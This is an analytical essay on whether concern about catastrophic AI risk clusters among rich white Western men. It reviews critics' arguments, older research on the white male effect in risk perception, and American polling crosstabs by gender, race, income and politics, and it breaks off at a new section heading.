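# Who worries about AI catastrophe: evidence by gender, race, income and country

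## The claim that AI catastrophe is a worry of rich Western men

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes mass death, a permanent loss of human control, or human extinction. Mathematicians raised versions of the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, but it reached a mass audience only in 2023, after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. In May of that year the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Some of the best-known AI researchers signed it.

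Critics commonly argue that fear of an AI catastrophe belongs to a small group of wealthy, white, Western men, and that it draws money and attention away from harms AI systems already do to other people, such as false accusations based on facial recognition errors or the constant monitoring of warehouse staff. This argument combines several claims, and critics do not all make the same ones.

### What the critics assert

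In June 2016, Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, made an early form of this complaint in the title of her New York Times (2016) essay, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. Four months later, she and the law scholar Ryan Calo published *There is a blind spot in AI research*. Crawford and Calo (2016) argued that fears about the future effects of AI were distracting researchers from the real risks of systems already in use. Such fears could distract researchers whoever held them, so this argument does not depend on the complaint in the earlier essay's title.

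The most elaborate version comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent years in the movement the pair now criticise. They coined the acronym TESCREAL, the subject of their 2024 paper, for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page introducing the paper, the values behind the drive for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most of what a human mind can) descend from Anglo-American eugenics, and attitudes such as racism, classism and sexism "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI".

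Gebru and Torres mainly criticize the people who build AGI or pay for it, but they also include people who fear AGI, whom they treat as a wing of the same movement. In a 2023 conversation published by Truthdig as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said that "doomers" and "accelerationists" want much the same future of digital minds and space colonies, and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everybody first. Torres also explained why longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, focus on AI. By one estimate, 10^58 people could live in the reachable universe, while about 1.3 billion people live in multidimensional poverty today. If the aim is to help as many people as possible, future people take priority by a vast margin, and AGI matters more than anything else because it could either create that future or destroy it.

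Gebru complained that this reasoning suits billionaires because it lets them take part in saving humanity without giving up their fortunes or looking at conditions in their own factories. She described the founding of OpenAI as saviourism by a "really homogeneous group of people". But she and Torres also named people who came to the worry from outside the TESCREAL bundle, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists behind modern machine learning. Torres recalled that longtermists had once found it hard to persuade researchers like them. Globaia, summarising the 2024 paper, cautions that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all of the views. The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative at all.

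Torres made the most explicit statement about race and sex in a 2023 Truthdig article, *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, but the statement is narrower than it sounds when quoted alone. Torres separates two meanings of "existential risk". In the ordinary sense, it means that everyone dies. In what Torres calls the canonical sense, it means anything that would stop humanity from reaching a particular high-tech future, and Torres describes the vision behind this definition as "designed by privileged white men at elite universities and within Silicon Valley". Torres says that of course everyone should care about existential risk in the ordinary sense, but doesn't think anyone has given a plausible account of how an AGI would kill us all.

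A more recent version of the claim focuses on power rather than identity. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan traces the idea of AI catastrophe from Cold War strategists through online forums to the boardrooms of AI companies. He argues that experts do not broadly agree that the danger is urgent, and that the idea spreads because "a well-resourced movement has given it money and access to power". His evidence is mostly about institutions, including grants that steer academic research, effective altruists who take government posts, and a British government taskforce with members linked to the movement. He mocks "tech bros", but his argument does not depend on the executives' gender.

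Gebru, Torres and O'Sullivan are describing authors, funders and executives, not predicting how ordinary people would answer a poll. O'Sullivan writes that superintelligence "has colonized our collective imagination", which suggests he would expect ordinary people to worry about it too. A poll that finds a worried public would therefore not refute most of his argument. It would count against the popular version of the claim, that only a small circle of rich men cares.

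### Why the source of a belief does not settle its truth

The demographics of the people who hold a belief cannot show whether it is true. Whether an argument that advanced AI could escape human control is sound does not depend on whether rich men or poor women accept it. Demographics may still be weak evidence, because a shared blind spot becomes a more likely explanation when an argument persuades only people of one background. But someone has to identify the blind spot, as Torres does in practice by attacking the scenarios themselves. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, calls the reality of the risk a core issue, because attention to a real threat of extinction is essential and attention to an imaginary one is a waste. Yet he also speculates about his opponents' psychology, suggesting that people who see society as a conflict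 between privileged and marginalised groups struggle with a danger that would kill everyone equally. He labels this as speculation and offers it only after he has argued for the risk, but, like the demographic argument, it does not show whether the risk is real.

Critics still have a reason to care about demographics, because money and attention are limited. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Blake Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that governments pass only so many laws a year and that academics cannot study every danger at once. They make no claim about race or wealth, and they think most of the people raising the alarm are sincere. The bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, in *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, share this concern but add the premise that a privileged group sets the agenda. They worry that talk of annihilation makes algorithmic bias look trivial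 and steers investors towards research on future threats, when the remedy lies in working with the communities that AI harms now. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank, likewise warned that a focus on superintelligence could shut important voices out of the policy debate. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, attributed the push to focus on extinction to "a powerful group of AI technologists". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) opens with the more general question of who gets to shape the field's goals.

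Häggström cites a little evidence against the critics' claim that worry about AI catastrophe takes attention and resources away from present harms. One analysis of what followed the public letters of spring 2023 found that the study of present-day AI harms gained attention and resources over the rest of that year. In an experiment, people who had first read about catastrophic risk gave more support to work on present harms. As Häggström says, neither result is conclusive. Too much else happened in 2023 to credit the letters with the gain, and we can't infer from an experiment on attitudes where a foundation will send its grants.

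### Three claims that evidence can test

The charge becomes testable once it is split into three claims, about concern, priority and representation.

The concern claim is that worry clusters among white, male, wealthy or Western people. It is best tested with prompted concern, the worry that people report when a question names the danger. Several good surveys showing clearly more worry in those groups than among everyone else would support the claim. Equal or lower worry in those groups would count against it. Lower worry is plausible because older American research found that white men on average rate many hazards as less risky than other people do, a pattern known as the white male effect. The result could also differ by trait. For example, women could worry more than men while people in rich countries worry more than people in poor ones. Even where there is a gap, worry may be common on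 both sides of it, as it would be if 60 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of another were worried.

According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), the Google co-founder Larry Page, who was worth about $120 billion, has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "sentimental nonsense". His case shows that not all very rich men worry about AI catastrophe, but individual cases can't show whether rich men worry more than other people on average.

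The priority version of the claim is that only rich Western men rank AI catastrophe among their top worries. Someone can agree that AI might kill everyone and still care more about rent, crime or a war in a neighbouring country. Surveys would support this version if all groups expressed similar concern when asked about the danger directly, but only rich Western men ranked it high against other problems or named it without prompting. The claim would be false if other groups ranked it just as high, or if almost nobody, including rich Western men, ranked it high. In the second case, critics could still fairly say that asking about the danger directly had made it seem more important to people than it is.

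The representation claim is that these men dominate the research and the public warnings. Testing it requires counts of staff, funders and signatories rather than public polls, and a base rate to compare them with, meaning the group's share of some larger population. Suppose that three-quarters of AI safety researchers are men. That is a large imbalance compared with the world's population. But if three-quarters of all AI researchers are also men, the imbalance comes from the profession rather than from the worry about catastrophe. The right base rate depends on the complaint. It is the profession if the question is whether the worry attracts an unusual sort of researcher, and the world's population if the question is who has the standing to speak for humanity. Counts by sex or race would also miss an imbalance between fields. Richards and colleagues noted that the leaders of AI ethics, the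 field that studies present harms, were missing from the signatories of the 2023 statements.

The representation claim could be true while the concern claim is false. A narrow group would then be speaking, without much of a mandate, about something that a much wider group also fears. That is a fair criticism of the spokesmen, but it doesn't mean they invented the fear.

### How to read the polls

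Evidence on concern and priority comes mostly from polls. The relevant figures are usually in the crosstabs rather than the headline result. Crosstabs are tables that split a poll's answers by gender, race, income or country. Readers can easily confuse the share of men who worry with the share of worriers who are men. Whether men worry more depends on how the share of men who worry compares with the share of women who do.

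Crosstabs are also noisy. The margin of error is the range within which sampling chance alone could move a figure, and the usual formula for it is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who give an answer and n is the number of people in the group. With 1,000 respondents split evenly, the margin is about 3 points either way. With 100, it is about 10. A comparison between two groups carries the error of both, so in a poll with 650 white and 100 Black respondents, a gap needs to exceed roughly 10 or 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The margin is wider still for the group the claim is about. If a poll of 1,000 Americans includes 300 white men and a fifth of them have high incomes, the figure for high-income white men is based on 60 people and has a margin of about 13 points. Pollsters also publish many crosstabs at once, and about one in twenty comparisons between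 groups that do not really differ will look significant by chance.

The margin of error formula assumes a probability sample, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Pollsters can get close to this by writing to randomly chosen addresses. Many online polls instead use an opt-in panel, a pool of volunteers from which the firm picks respondents and then weights their answers to match the population. Weighting can correct a panel that has too few women over 65, but it can't do much if the women over 65 who join panels feel differently about technology from those who don't. The margin of error doesn't account for that difference. In poorer countries, an online panel may miss most of the people the comparison is meant to cover. A five-point gap in a single opt-in poll is therefore very weak evidence, and the same gap in six polls by different firms is much stronger,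 though firms with similar panels can share a bias.

Survey answers also depend on the wording of the question. People can agree that "AI is risky" because of scams, lost jobs or bad medical advice. "AI is a threat" leaves open whether the threat is to a career, a country or the species. Only a question that asks directly whether AI could end the human race addresses the subject of the critics' charge, and a group that scores high on "risky" may not score high on that question. Even a yes to the extinction question shows only that someone thinks extinction is possible. A person who puts the chance at one in a thousand can honestly say yes without thinking it likely or worrying about it.

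"Don't know" answers can also hide a gap between groups. In a hypothetical survey, 40 per cent of both men and women say AI could end humanity, 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women say it could not, and the rest are unsure. Men and women appear to agree, but among those with an opinion, 53 per cent of women and 44 per cent of men say it could.

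## Risk research before AI: why white men tended to see less danger

Research on the white male effect, the tendency of white men to see less danger than other people do, began with surveys about nuclear waste, pesticides, smoking and similar hazards, long before pollsters asked about AI. If people judge AI the way they judge those hazards, white men will tend to worry about it less than others do, contrary to the concern claim.

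### The 1994 study

The psychologist Paul Slovic and two colleagues at Decision Research, a research institute in Oregon, found the white male effect by accident. Slovic recalls in Science News' *Risky Business* that they "just happened to run the data by race and gender" and that the pattern was obvious.

*Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) is based on a telephone survey of a random sample of 1,512 English-speaking Americans. The survey ran from November 1992 to January 1993 and had a response rate of about 51 per cent. Respondents rated the risk that each of 25 hazards posed to the health of the American public, on a four-point scale of almost no risk (1), slight (2), moderate (3) and high (4). The hazards included nuclear power plants, radon, alcohol, suntanning and commercial air travel.

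Averaged over all 25 hazards, white men gave a rating of 2.8. White women and nonwhite men both averaged 3.1, and nonwhite women 3.3. White men therefore put the typical hazard just below "moderate", and everyone else put it just above. That is a modest gap, but it was remarkably consistent. White women rated every one of the 25 hazards significantly higher than white men did, and nonwhite men did so for 20 of them. (The same people rated all 25, so these are not 25 independent confirmations.)

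Flynn and colleagues also claimed that nonwhite men and women saw risk in much the same way, but the evidence for this is weaker. The two groups differed significantly only on stress, but the survey included just 97 nonwhite men and 117 nonwhite women, too few to detect a small difference reliably. The label "nonwhite" also combined 113 Black, 58 Hispanic, 28 American Indian and 15 Asian respondents, and there was no particular reason to expect these groups to agree.

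### The white men who saw least danger

A minority of white men accounted for the gap in average risk ratings between white men and everyone else. Flynn and colleagues ranked the 616 white men by average rating and removed the lowest scorers one at a time until those remaining had the same average as the rest of the sample, which meant removing 246. Later papers usually put the removed group at 30 per cent of white men, but the counts in Flynn and colleagues' manuscript give 40 per cent.

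This procedure would produce such a group whenever one average is lower than another, so it can't show by itself that the 246 were a distinct type of person. The share of other people who scored as low is more informative. Low ratings were far more common among white men, but by the manuscript's counts, about 15 per cent of white women, 16 per cent of nonwhite men and 6 per cent of nonwhite women scored in the same range.

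The 246 tended to be better educated, richer and more conservative than the other respondents. About 43 per cent had a college degree, against 26 per cent of the others, 32 per cent had a household income above $50,000, against 21 per cent, and 48 per cent were conservative, against 33 per cent. They were also more likely to trust government and industry to manage the risks of technology (48 against 31 per cent), and to trust the experts and engineers who build, operate and regulate nuclear plants (63 against 40 per cent). Half of them rejected the idea that local residents should be able to shut a badly run nuclear plant, compared with a quarter of the others.

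These comparisons are between the 246 white men and everyone else, including women, not just the other 370 white men. Some of the gap in income and education may therefore reflect that white men in 1992 earned more and had more schooling than other Americans.

Finucane, Slovic and colleagues (2000) ran a new national survey for *Gender, Race, and Perceived Risk*. They again found that white men differed from other groups, but the pattern across race and gender was more complicated than the first study had suggested. Asian men resembled white men in their ratings of certain risks. A separate study of Taiwanese Americans found that the men rated health and technology risks about as low as white men did. The low raters may therefore have had something in common other than being white.

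The effect also appeared among people who lived near the hazard. *Gender, Race, and Perceived Environmental Risk* (Marshall, 2004) used a survey of residents of "Cancer Alley", the heavily polluted stretch of the Mississippi between Baton Rouge and New Orleans. Women saw more environmental risk than men, and Black residents saw more than white residents. White men with extreme views accounted for much of the difference.

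### Power and vulnerability

Biology is unlikely to explain why women worried more than men. An innate difference should have produced a similar gap among white and nonwhite people, but the gap was smaller among nonwhite people. Ignorance of science doesn't explain it either, since female physical scientists rate nuclear risks higher than their male colleagues do.

Flynn and colleagues proposed instead that white men see less risk because they "create, manage, control, and benefit from so much of it". People with less power are more exposed to hazards and gain less from the technologies that produce them. In the 1992 survey, 45 per cent of white respondents agreed there were serious environmental health problems where they lived. The figure was about 20 points higher among nonwhite respondents and about 30 points higher among Hispanic respondents. Some of the extra worry may accurately reflect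 worse surroundings.

Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004) tested this explanation directly. Later researchers report that feelings of vulnerability and distrust helped predict how much risk people saw, but that gender and race still predicted it after the analysis accounted for those feelings. Vulnerability therefore seems to be only part of the explanation.

### Worldview and identity

The law professor Dan Kahan offered a different explanation, based on what some white men value rather than on what white men have. In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) argued that people credit or dismiss claims of danger in ways that protect the standing of the groups they identify with, a tendency they called identity-protective cognition. For example, a man whose status rests on a career in industry has a motive to doubt that industry is poisoning a river,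 because the poisoning would give the government grounds to restrict work he takes pride in and his neighbours grounds to resent him.

To test the idea, the team surveyed 1,844 American adults by telephone in the summer of 2004, with extra interviews to raise the number of Black respondents. People answered 32 questions about their values, which placed them on two scales. The first runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism. Hierarchists were more likely to agree, for example, that the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights. The second runs from individualism, the view that people should fend for themselves, to solidarism, the view that society should look after its members. Splitting each scale at its midpoint gave four worldviews. Among white men, 49 per cent were hierarchical individualists, compared with 31 per cent of white women and about a tenth of Black respondents.

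Respondents also rated the seriousness of three environmental risks: nuclear power, global warming and pollution in general. A 2005 draft of the study, *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, gives the average rating for each combination of group and worldview, with higher numbers meaning more concern. The team revised the draft substantially before publication.

| | Hierarchical individualists | Hierarchical solidarists | Egalitarian individualists | Egalitarian solidarists |
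|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 2.61 | 2.80 | 3.10 | 3.23 |
| White women | 2.90 | 3.07 | 3.28 | 3.35 |
| Black men | 3.21 | 3.33 | 3.25 | 3.38 |
| Black women | 3.31 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.34 |

Worldview mattered a lot for white men, whose average rose by more than 0.6 points from the left of the table to the right. It made almost no difference among Black respondents, but very few of them are in the cells on the left. The draft's percentages imply that only about a dozen Black men were hierarchical individualists. Among egalitarian solidarists, none of the groups differed significantly from each other.

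The main regression, which estimates the effect of each trait while holding the others equal, gave a similar result. Before the researchers took worldview into account, being female had a coefficient of 0.14 and being Black had one of 0.05, where zero means no relation to environmental concern. When they added a variable for white male hierarchists, the coefficients fell to 0.03 and 0.02, which chance could easily produce. Kahan and colleagues concluded that the white male effect was an artefact of worldview, and that gender and race as such did not influence how people saw risk.

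The draft's numbers don't fully support that conclusion. About two-thirds of the white men counted as hierarchists, so a variable for white male hierarchists overlaps heavily with being a white man, and adding it was bound to shrink the coefficients for gender and race. In the table, which avoids this problem, white women were significantly more concerned than white men in three of the four columns. The gap narrows from 0.29 among hierarchical individualists to 0.12 among egalitarian solidarists. Worldview clearly explains a good part of the white male effect in these data, but I think some of the effect remains.

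The same survey asked whether women who get abortions put their health in danger. Kahan and colleagues expected hierarchical women to be the most worried, because many of them take their social standing from motherhood and see abortion rights as belittling it. The results matched this prediction, and no gender difference remained once the analysis treated hierarchical women separately. This finding is useful because an explanation built only to fit unworried white men would not have predicted it. But Black respondents were also more concerned about abortion than white respondents, and that difference did not shrink when the researchers controlled for worldview.

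### Conservatism

The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap looked to politics for an explanation. Mooney (2011), in *Cool Dudes*, summarises their study of American attitudes to climate change. In that study, 39 per cent of conservative white men did not worry about climate change at all, compared with 14 per cent of the general public, and 59 per cent denied that scientists agreed about it, compared with 32 per cent of all adults.

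A press report quoted in Hot Air's *Study* (2011) compares conservative white men with conservative white women. About 30 per cent of the men thought that the effects of global warming would never happen, compared with 15 per cent of the women and 7 per cent of all adults other than conservative white men. McCright attributed the women's answers mainly to their politics. That seems fair, since they were about twice as likely as other adults to dismiss the problem. But conservative white men were about twice as likely to do so as conservative white women, so conservatism alone doesn't explain the men's answers.

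This helps explain an apparent conflict with the 1994 study. When Flynn and colleagues controlled for political views, income and education, the white male effect barely shrank. But they assumed that conservatism shifts everyone's answers by the same amount. McCright and Dunlap, like Kahan, allowed conservatism to have a larger effect among white men, and found that it did. A follow-up study by McCright and Dunlap found the same pattern across a wide range of environmental risks.

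Politics and worldview overlap too much for the data to separate them cleanly. McCright and Dunlap also think some people defend the existing order simply because it exists, whether or not their own group gains from it. Kahan, writing for the Cultural Cognition Project (2012), the research group behind the worldview studies, praised their evidence but considered this idea a rival to his own explanation and wanted a study that tested the two against each other.

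### Where the pattern fades or reverses

White men worry more than other people about some risks, so a higher tolerance for risk cannot alone explain why they tend to see less danger. In a national sample of 800 people in 2012, Kahan asked about the danger that high business taxes pose to health, safety or prosperity. White men were more worried than other people, and hierarchical individualists again accounted for the difference.

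In a 2013 post for the Cultural Cognition Project, he published results for a longer list of risks. White men who were hierarchical individualists worried less than everyone else about climate change and guns. They worried more about restrictions on handguns, environmental and other government regulation, legal marijuana and privately owned drones. Hardly anyone in either group worried about childhood vaccines. Both groups thought genetically modified food was risky, to about the same degree.

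The economist Julie Nelson criticized more broadly the idea that women are by nature more cautious. By Kahan's account, she reviewed studies from economics, decision theory and risk research and found that the size of the gender gap varied widely between settings, and that the gap disappeared when the experiments were changed in certain ways. He thought her most interesting point was that men look more tolerant of risk only when researchers leave out the things that frighten men. Flynn's 25 hazards included no taxes or regulations. Even on a conventional list, women don't always give the higher ratings. In a Canadian survey that Flynn and colleagues cite, they rated 37 of 38 hazards higher than men did, and the only exception was heart pacemakers.

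The effect also looks different in Sweden. Olofsson and Rashid (2011), in *The White (Male) Effect and Risk Perception*, used a national survey of 1,472 people from the winter of 2005. Men and women did not differ significantly in how much risk they saw, but people with a foreign background saw more than native Swedes. They attribute the lack of a significant gender difference to Sweden's relative equality between the sexes, and suggest renaming the white male effect the "societal inequality effect".

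Their result fits the vulnerability explanation well, since the gender gap is missing in a country where women have more power, and the ethnic gap persists where minorities still face discrimination. But Sweden differs from the United States in many ways besides equality, and a survey of one country can't show which difference is responsible. Earlier Swedish studies of nuclear waste and prescription drugs, cited by Flynn and colleagues, also found that men saw less risk. Olofsson and Öhman (2015), who used Swedish surveys from 2005 to 2008, found that the direction of the gender gap depended on the kind of risk. Men rated familiar and dreaded risks lower than women did, but rated risks classed as controlled higher. Differences in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall average.

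### What this predicts for AI

If Americans judge AI as they judged those 25 hazards, white men should report less worry about an AI catastrophe than white women or people of colour do, which is the opposite of the concern claim. The gap should be moderate, with many worried white men and many unworried women. Conservative white men who trust companies and experts should be among the least worried. The prediction that richer people worry less is weaker. Flynn's low raters were richer than other people, but in Kahan's regressions income had almost no relation to environmental concern once the other traits were held equal.

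Nuclear power may be the closest match on Flynn's list to catastrophic AI risk, since experts run it, the worst accident would be terrible, and outsiders have to take the operators' word for its safety. It showed one of the widest gaps between white men and everyone else, but suntanning and stress did too, which makes the resemblance weak evidence that AI would show a similar gap. Genetically modified food was also a new technology that experts controlled, and it showed no such gap. All of these surveys date from 2013 or earlier, and a conservative who trusted industry in 1992 may not trust Silicon Valley now.

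The prediction has no bearing on the representation claim. Flynn and colleagues found white men at both the worried and relaxed ends of their scale, and a movement of a few thousand people could draw all its members from the worried end without affecting the national average.

Kahan's own theory gives the best reason to doubt that the pattern will carry over to AI. If people fear whatever threatens their standing, white men might fear AI. Pollution mostly harms people with little power, but a superintelligent system that escaped human control would also take power from the executives, engineers and officials who have it now. A critic could therefore argue that concern for their standing explains both why men at the top fear superintelligence and why they don't fear pollution. The drone result makes this a little more plausible, because it shows that hierarchical, individualistic white men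 can be more worried than other people about a new machine.

But the theory could explain the opposite result just as easily. AI is also a large private industry, and accepting that it might kill everyone means accepting a reason to regulate it. On that view, the men who dismissed climate change should dismiss AI catastrophe too. Extinction would also kill everyone as well as ending the status of powerful people, so no one group obviously has a special stake in fearing it.

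A pollster could find out which reading is right by measuring worldviews and asking about AI in the same survey. If threatened status is behind the fear, hierarchical white men should worry more about AI escaping human control than egalitarian white men do, the reverse of what Kahan found for climate change. They should also worry more than women and people of colour who share their worldview. If the industry reading is right, hierarchical white men should worry less than both of these groups.

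## American polls on human extinction, by gender, race and income

The polling company YouGov has asked Americans several times since 2023 how concerned they are, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". People can answer very, somewhat, not very or not at all concerned, or not sure. Because the question names extinction, the answers can be used to test both the concern claim and the opposite prediction from the older risk research.

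### The trend since 2023

In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults the question, and 19 per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned, a total of 46 per cent. The total was 43 per cent in November, when YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a survey of 1,110 adults at the end of 2024, which used the same wording and found 36 per cent. YouGov (2025) reported 37 per cent in March 2025 and 43 per cent in June, and YouGov (2026) found 45 per cent among 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April 2026. Changes of two or three points between polls of this size could easily be due to chance, but the fall of about ten points and the recovery are too large for that.

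Respondents in the first poll had just answered one question about AI overtaking human intelligence and another that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which could have alarmed them. Within days, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens to check. It dropped the question about intelligence, moved the one about risks to later in the poll, and began by asking how likely humanity was to end from any cause. It also listed AI alongside eight other threats, and put the question about concern only to people who thought AI could possibly end humanity, which excluded 10 per cent. Total concern was again 46 per cent.

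In the second poll, 43 per cent of respondents were concerned about human extinction in general when asked before any mention of AI. More were later concerned about extinction by AI, even though that is only one form of human extinction. Something similar may have happened in early 2026. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 41 per cent were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Shortly afterwards, 45 per cent told the same firm they were concerned that AI would do so. Both differences are small enough to be chance, but naming a specific cause probably does prompt some people to report a worry they wouldn't otherwise have expressed. That would inflate the totals, but it would distort a comparison between groups only if it affected some groups more than others.

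### Who was concerned in April 2026

The table gives the April 2026 answers as percentages of each group. Some rows don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

| Group | Number of people | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned | Not very or not at all concerned | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,098 | 18 | 45 | 38 | 18 |
| Men | 533 | 16 | 45 | 40 | 16 |
| Women | 565 | 20 | 46 | 35 | 20 |
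| White | 722 | 14 | 43 | 41 | 16 |
| Black | 141 | 25 | 45 | 32 | 22 |
| Hispanic | 156 | 27 | 47 | 28 | 26 |
| Family income under $50,000 | 410 | 22 | 49 | 32 | 20 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 305 | 14 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Over $100,000 | 254 | 15 | 43 | 46 | 11 |
| No college degree | 711 | 20 | 46 | 32 | 22 |
| College degree | 387 | 14 | 43 | 48 | 10 |

Total concern hardly varied by gender, race or income. Women were one point above men, Black respondents two points above white respondents, and Hispanic respondents four points above white respondents. The largest of these gaps was by income, with the poorest group six points above the richest, contrary to the critics' claim. Men in the same poll were much more positive than women about AI's effect on society, but about as likely to worry that it would end the human race.

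Only 14 per cent of white respondents were very concerned, compared with 25 per cent of Black respondents and 27 per cent of Hispanic respondents. The totals differ less because 29 per cent of white respondents were somewhat concerned, against 20 per cent of each of the other groups. A tendency to choose the ends of a scale doesn't explain this pattern well, because it should also have produced more "not at all concerned" answers among Black and Hispanic respondents. They gave fewer of those answers (13 per cent in each group, against 17 per cent of white respondents).

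### How much of this could be chance

The margin of error on the racial gap depends partly on how YouGov weights its sample. Someone from a group that is scarce among the respondents counts for more than one person, and someone from an overrepresented group counts for less. In the April 2026 poll, the weights ran from about 0.05 to 5, with an average of one and a standard deviation of 0.809. Uneven weights make a result less precise, because it leans more heavily on fewer people. The usual approximation is that they multiply the variance by one plus the square of the standard deviation:

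1 + 0.809² ≈ 1.65

The standard error and margin of error both grow by a factor of the square root of 1.65, or about 1.29. The 1,099 respondents provide about as much information as 660 equally weighted people would. For the whole sample, the ordinary formula gives a margin of 3.0 points, and multiplying by 1.29 gives 3.8, the figure YouGov publishes.

The same factor can be applied to the gap between the 14 per cent of 722 white respondents and the 25 per cent of 141 Black respondents who were very concerned:

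1.96 × 1.29 × √(0.14 × 0.86 / 722 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 141) ≈ 0.098

The margin of error is about 10 points, so the 11-point gap only just exceeds it. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of Black respondents.

The factor of 1.29 is approximate for subgroups because YouGov publishes the spread of the weights only for the whole sample. If the right factor for this comparison were 1.45, the margin would be as large as the gap. Rounding in the published percentages could also move the gap by up to a point either way. This is also only one of many comparisons in the table.

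The results for Hispanic respondents make it more likely that there is a real difference. The share who were very concerned was 13 points higher than among white respondents, with a margin of error of between 9 and 10 points. About 26 per cent of the 297 Black and Hispanic respondents were very concerned, 12 points more than among white respondents, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The much larger poll of April 2023 partly supports this. An informal reading of its crosstabs, without significance tests, suggests that Black respondents were somewhat more concerned than white respondents, but Hispanic respondents were not.

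None of the gaps in total concern passes the same test. The one-point gap between men and women has a margin of error of nearly 8 points, and the six-point gap between the lowest and highest income groups has a margin of about 10. The groups could still differ. Allowing for sampling error alone, women could be as much as 9 points more concerned than men, or as much as 7 points less. People with high incomes could be up to 4 points more concerned than people with low incomes, or up to 16 points less. But the poll makes it unlikely that men or people with high incomes are far more worried than others.

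These margins don't account for any bias from YouGov's opt-in panel. A probability sample would avoid that bias, but wouldn't necessarily be more precise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey of 1,330 adults from a probability-based panel in which weighting multiplied the variance by 1.68, almost the same as in YouGov's poll.

### People who were not sure

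Similar shares of people without a degree and graduates were concerned (46 and 43 per cent). But graduates were much more likely to say they were not concerned, by 48 per cent to 32. That 16-point gap is about twice its margin of error, which makes it one of the most reliable differences in the table. Among people without a degree, 22 per cent were unsure, compared with 10 per cent of graduates.

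Income shows the same pattern. People in households earning over $100,000 were more likely to be not concerned than those in households earning under $50,000 (46 per cent against 32 per cent) and less likely to be unsure (11 per cent against 20 per cent).

One way to allow for this is to leave out respondents who were unsure. Among the rest, 59 per cent of people without a degree were concerned, compared with 47 per cent of graduates. By income, the figures were about 60 per cent for the lowest group and 48 per cent for the highest. By race, they were 51 per cent for white, 58 per cent for Black and 63 per cent for Hispanic respondents. The gap between women and men was still small, at 57 to 53 per cent.

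This calculation assumes that unsure people would divide in the same way as the rest of their group. That may be wrong, because someone who has never thought about the question may have no worry to report. The original percentages are therefore the better measure of how many people say they worry. Graduates and people with high incomes are more likely than others to say they are not concerned, which is the better measure of who dismisses the danger. This fits the older finding that people who saw the least risk in other technologies tended to be richer and better educated, and it is the opposite of what the critics' claim implies.

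These results fit the white male effect less closely. Flynn and colleagues found a clear difference between white men and white women on all 25 of their hazards, whereas men and women barely differ here. Women gave slightly more "very concerned" answers and slightly fewer "not concerned" ones, as the older research would predict, but both differences are within the margin of error.

### Age, familiarity with AI and politics

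In the second poll of April 2023, the most striking divide was by age. Sixty per cent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Three years later, the figures were 43 and 44 per cent. Since the age gap disappeared, the small gender and income gaps of 2026 may not last either.

Worry was also more common among people familiar with AI. In the same 2023 poll, 63 per cent of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, against 37 per cent of those who never did. In the late 2024 survey, concern was 49 per cent among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 13 points above the overall figure. Age could explain these results, since young people were more worried in 2023 and may also have used AI more. Familiarity with AI could also affect the comparison by gender, since YouGov found in June 2025 that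 men were more likely than women to use AI for many purposes. If people who use AI more are still more worried, men's heavier use may be raising their average, and women might be more worried than men who use AI equally often. The crosstabs can't test this because they split the sample by only one trait at a time.

On the question about technology in general, 43 per cent of people who had ever worked in the tech industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41 per cent of all Americans. The main difference was that tech workers were less likely to be unsure, and 51 per cent of them said they were not concerned.

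The clearest new divide is political. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in a poll published in about September 2026. The share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45 to 44 per cent.

Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports a similar change among liberals on a broader question. It draws on Pew's national panel, which is close to a probability sample and so stronger than YouGov's volunteer sample. Between 2023 and June 2026, the share of liberal Democrats who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 45 to 63 per cent. Among conservative Republicans it fell by 14 points. Views among moderates in either party did not change significantly. The question covers every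 kind of worry about AI, so it doesn't measure how many people fear extinction, but the results suggest that the political shift is not an artifact of YouGov's sampling.

Conservatives now worry less than liberals about AI, roughly as research on older hazards would predict. This pattern was absent in 2023, when AI was less of a party issue. If the divide lasts, white men may start to look less worried than other Americans just because a larger share of them are conservative.

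### When pollsters ask in other ways

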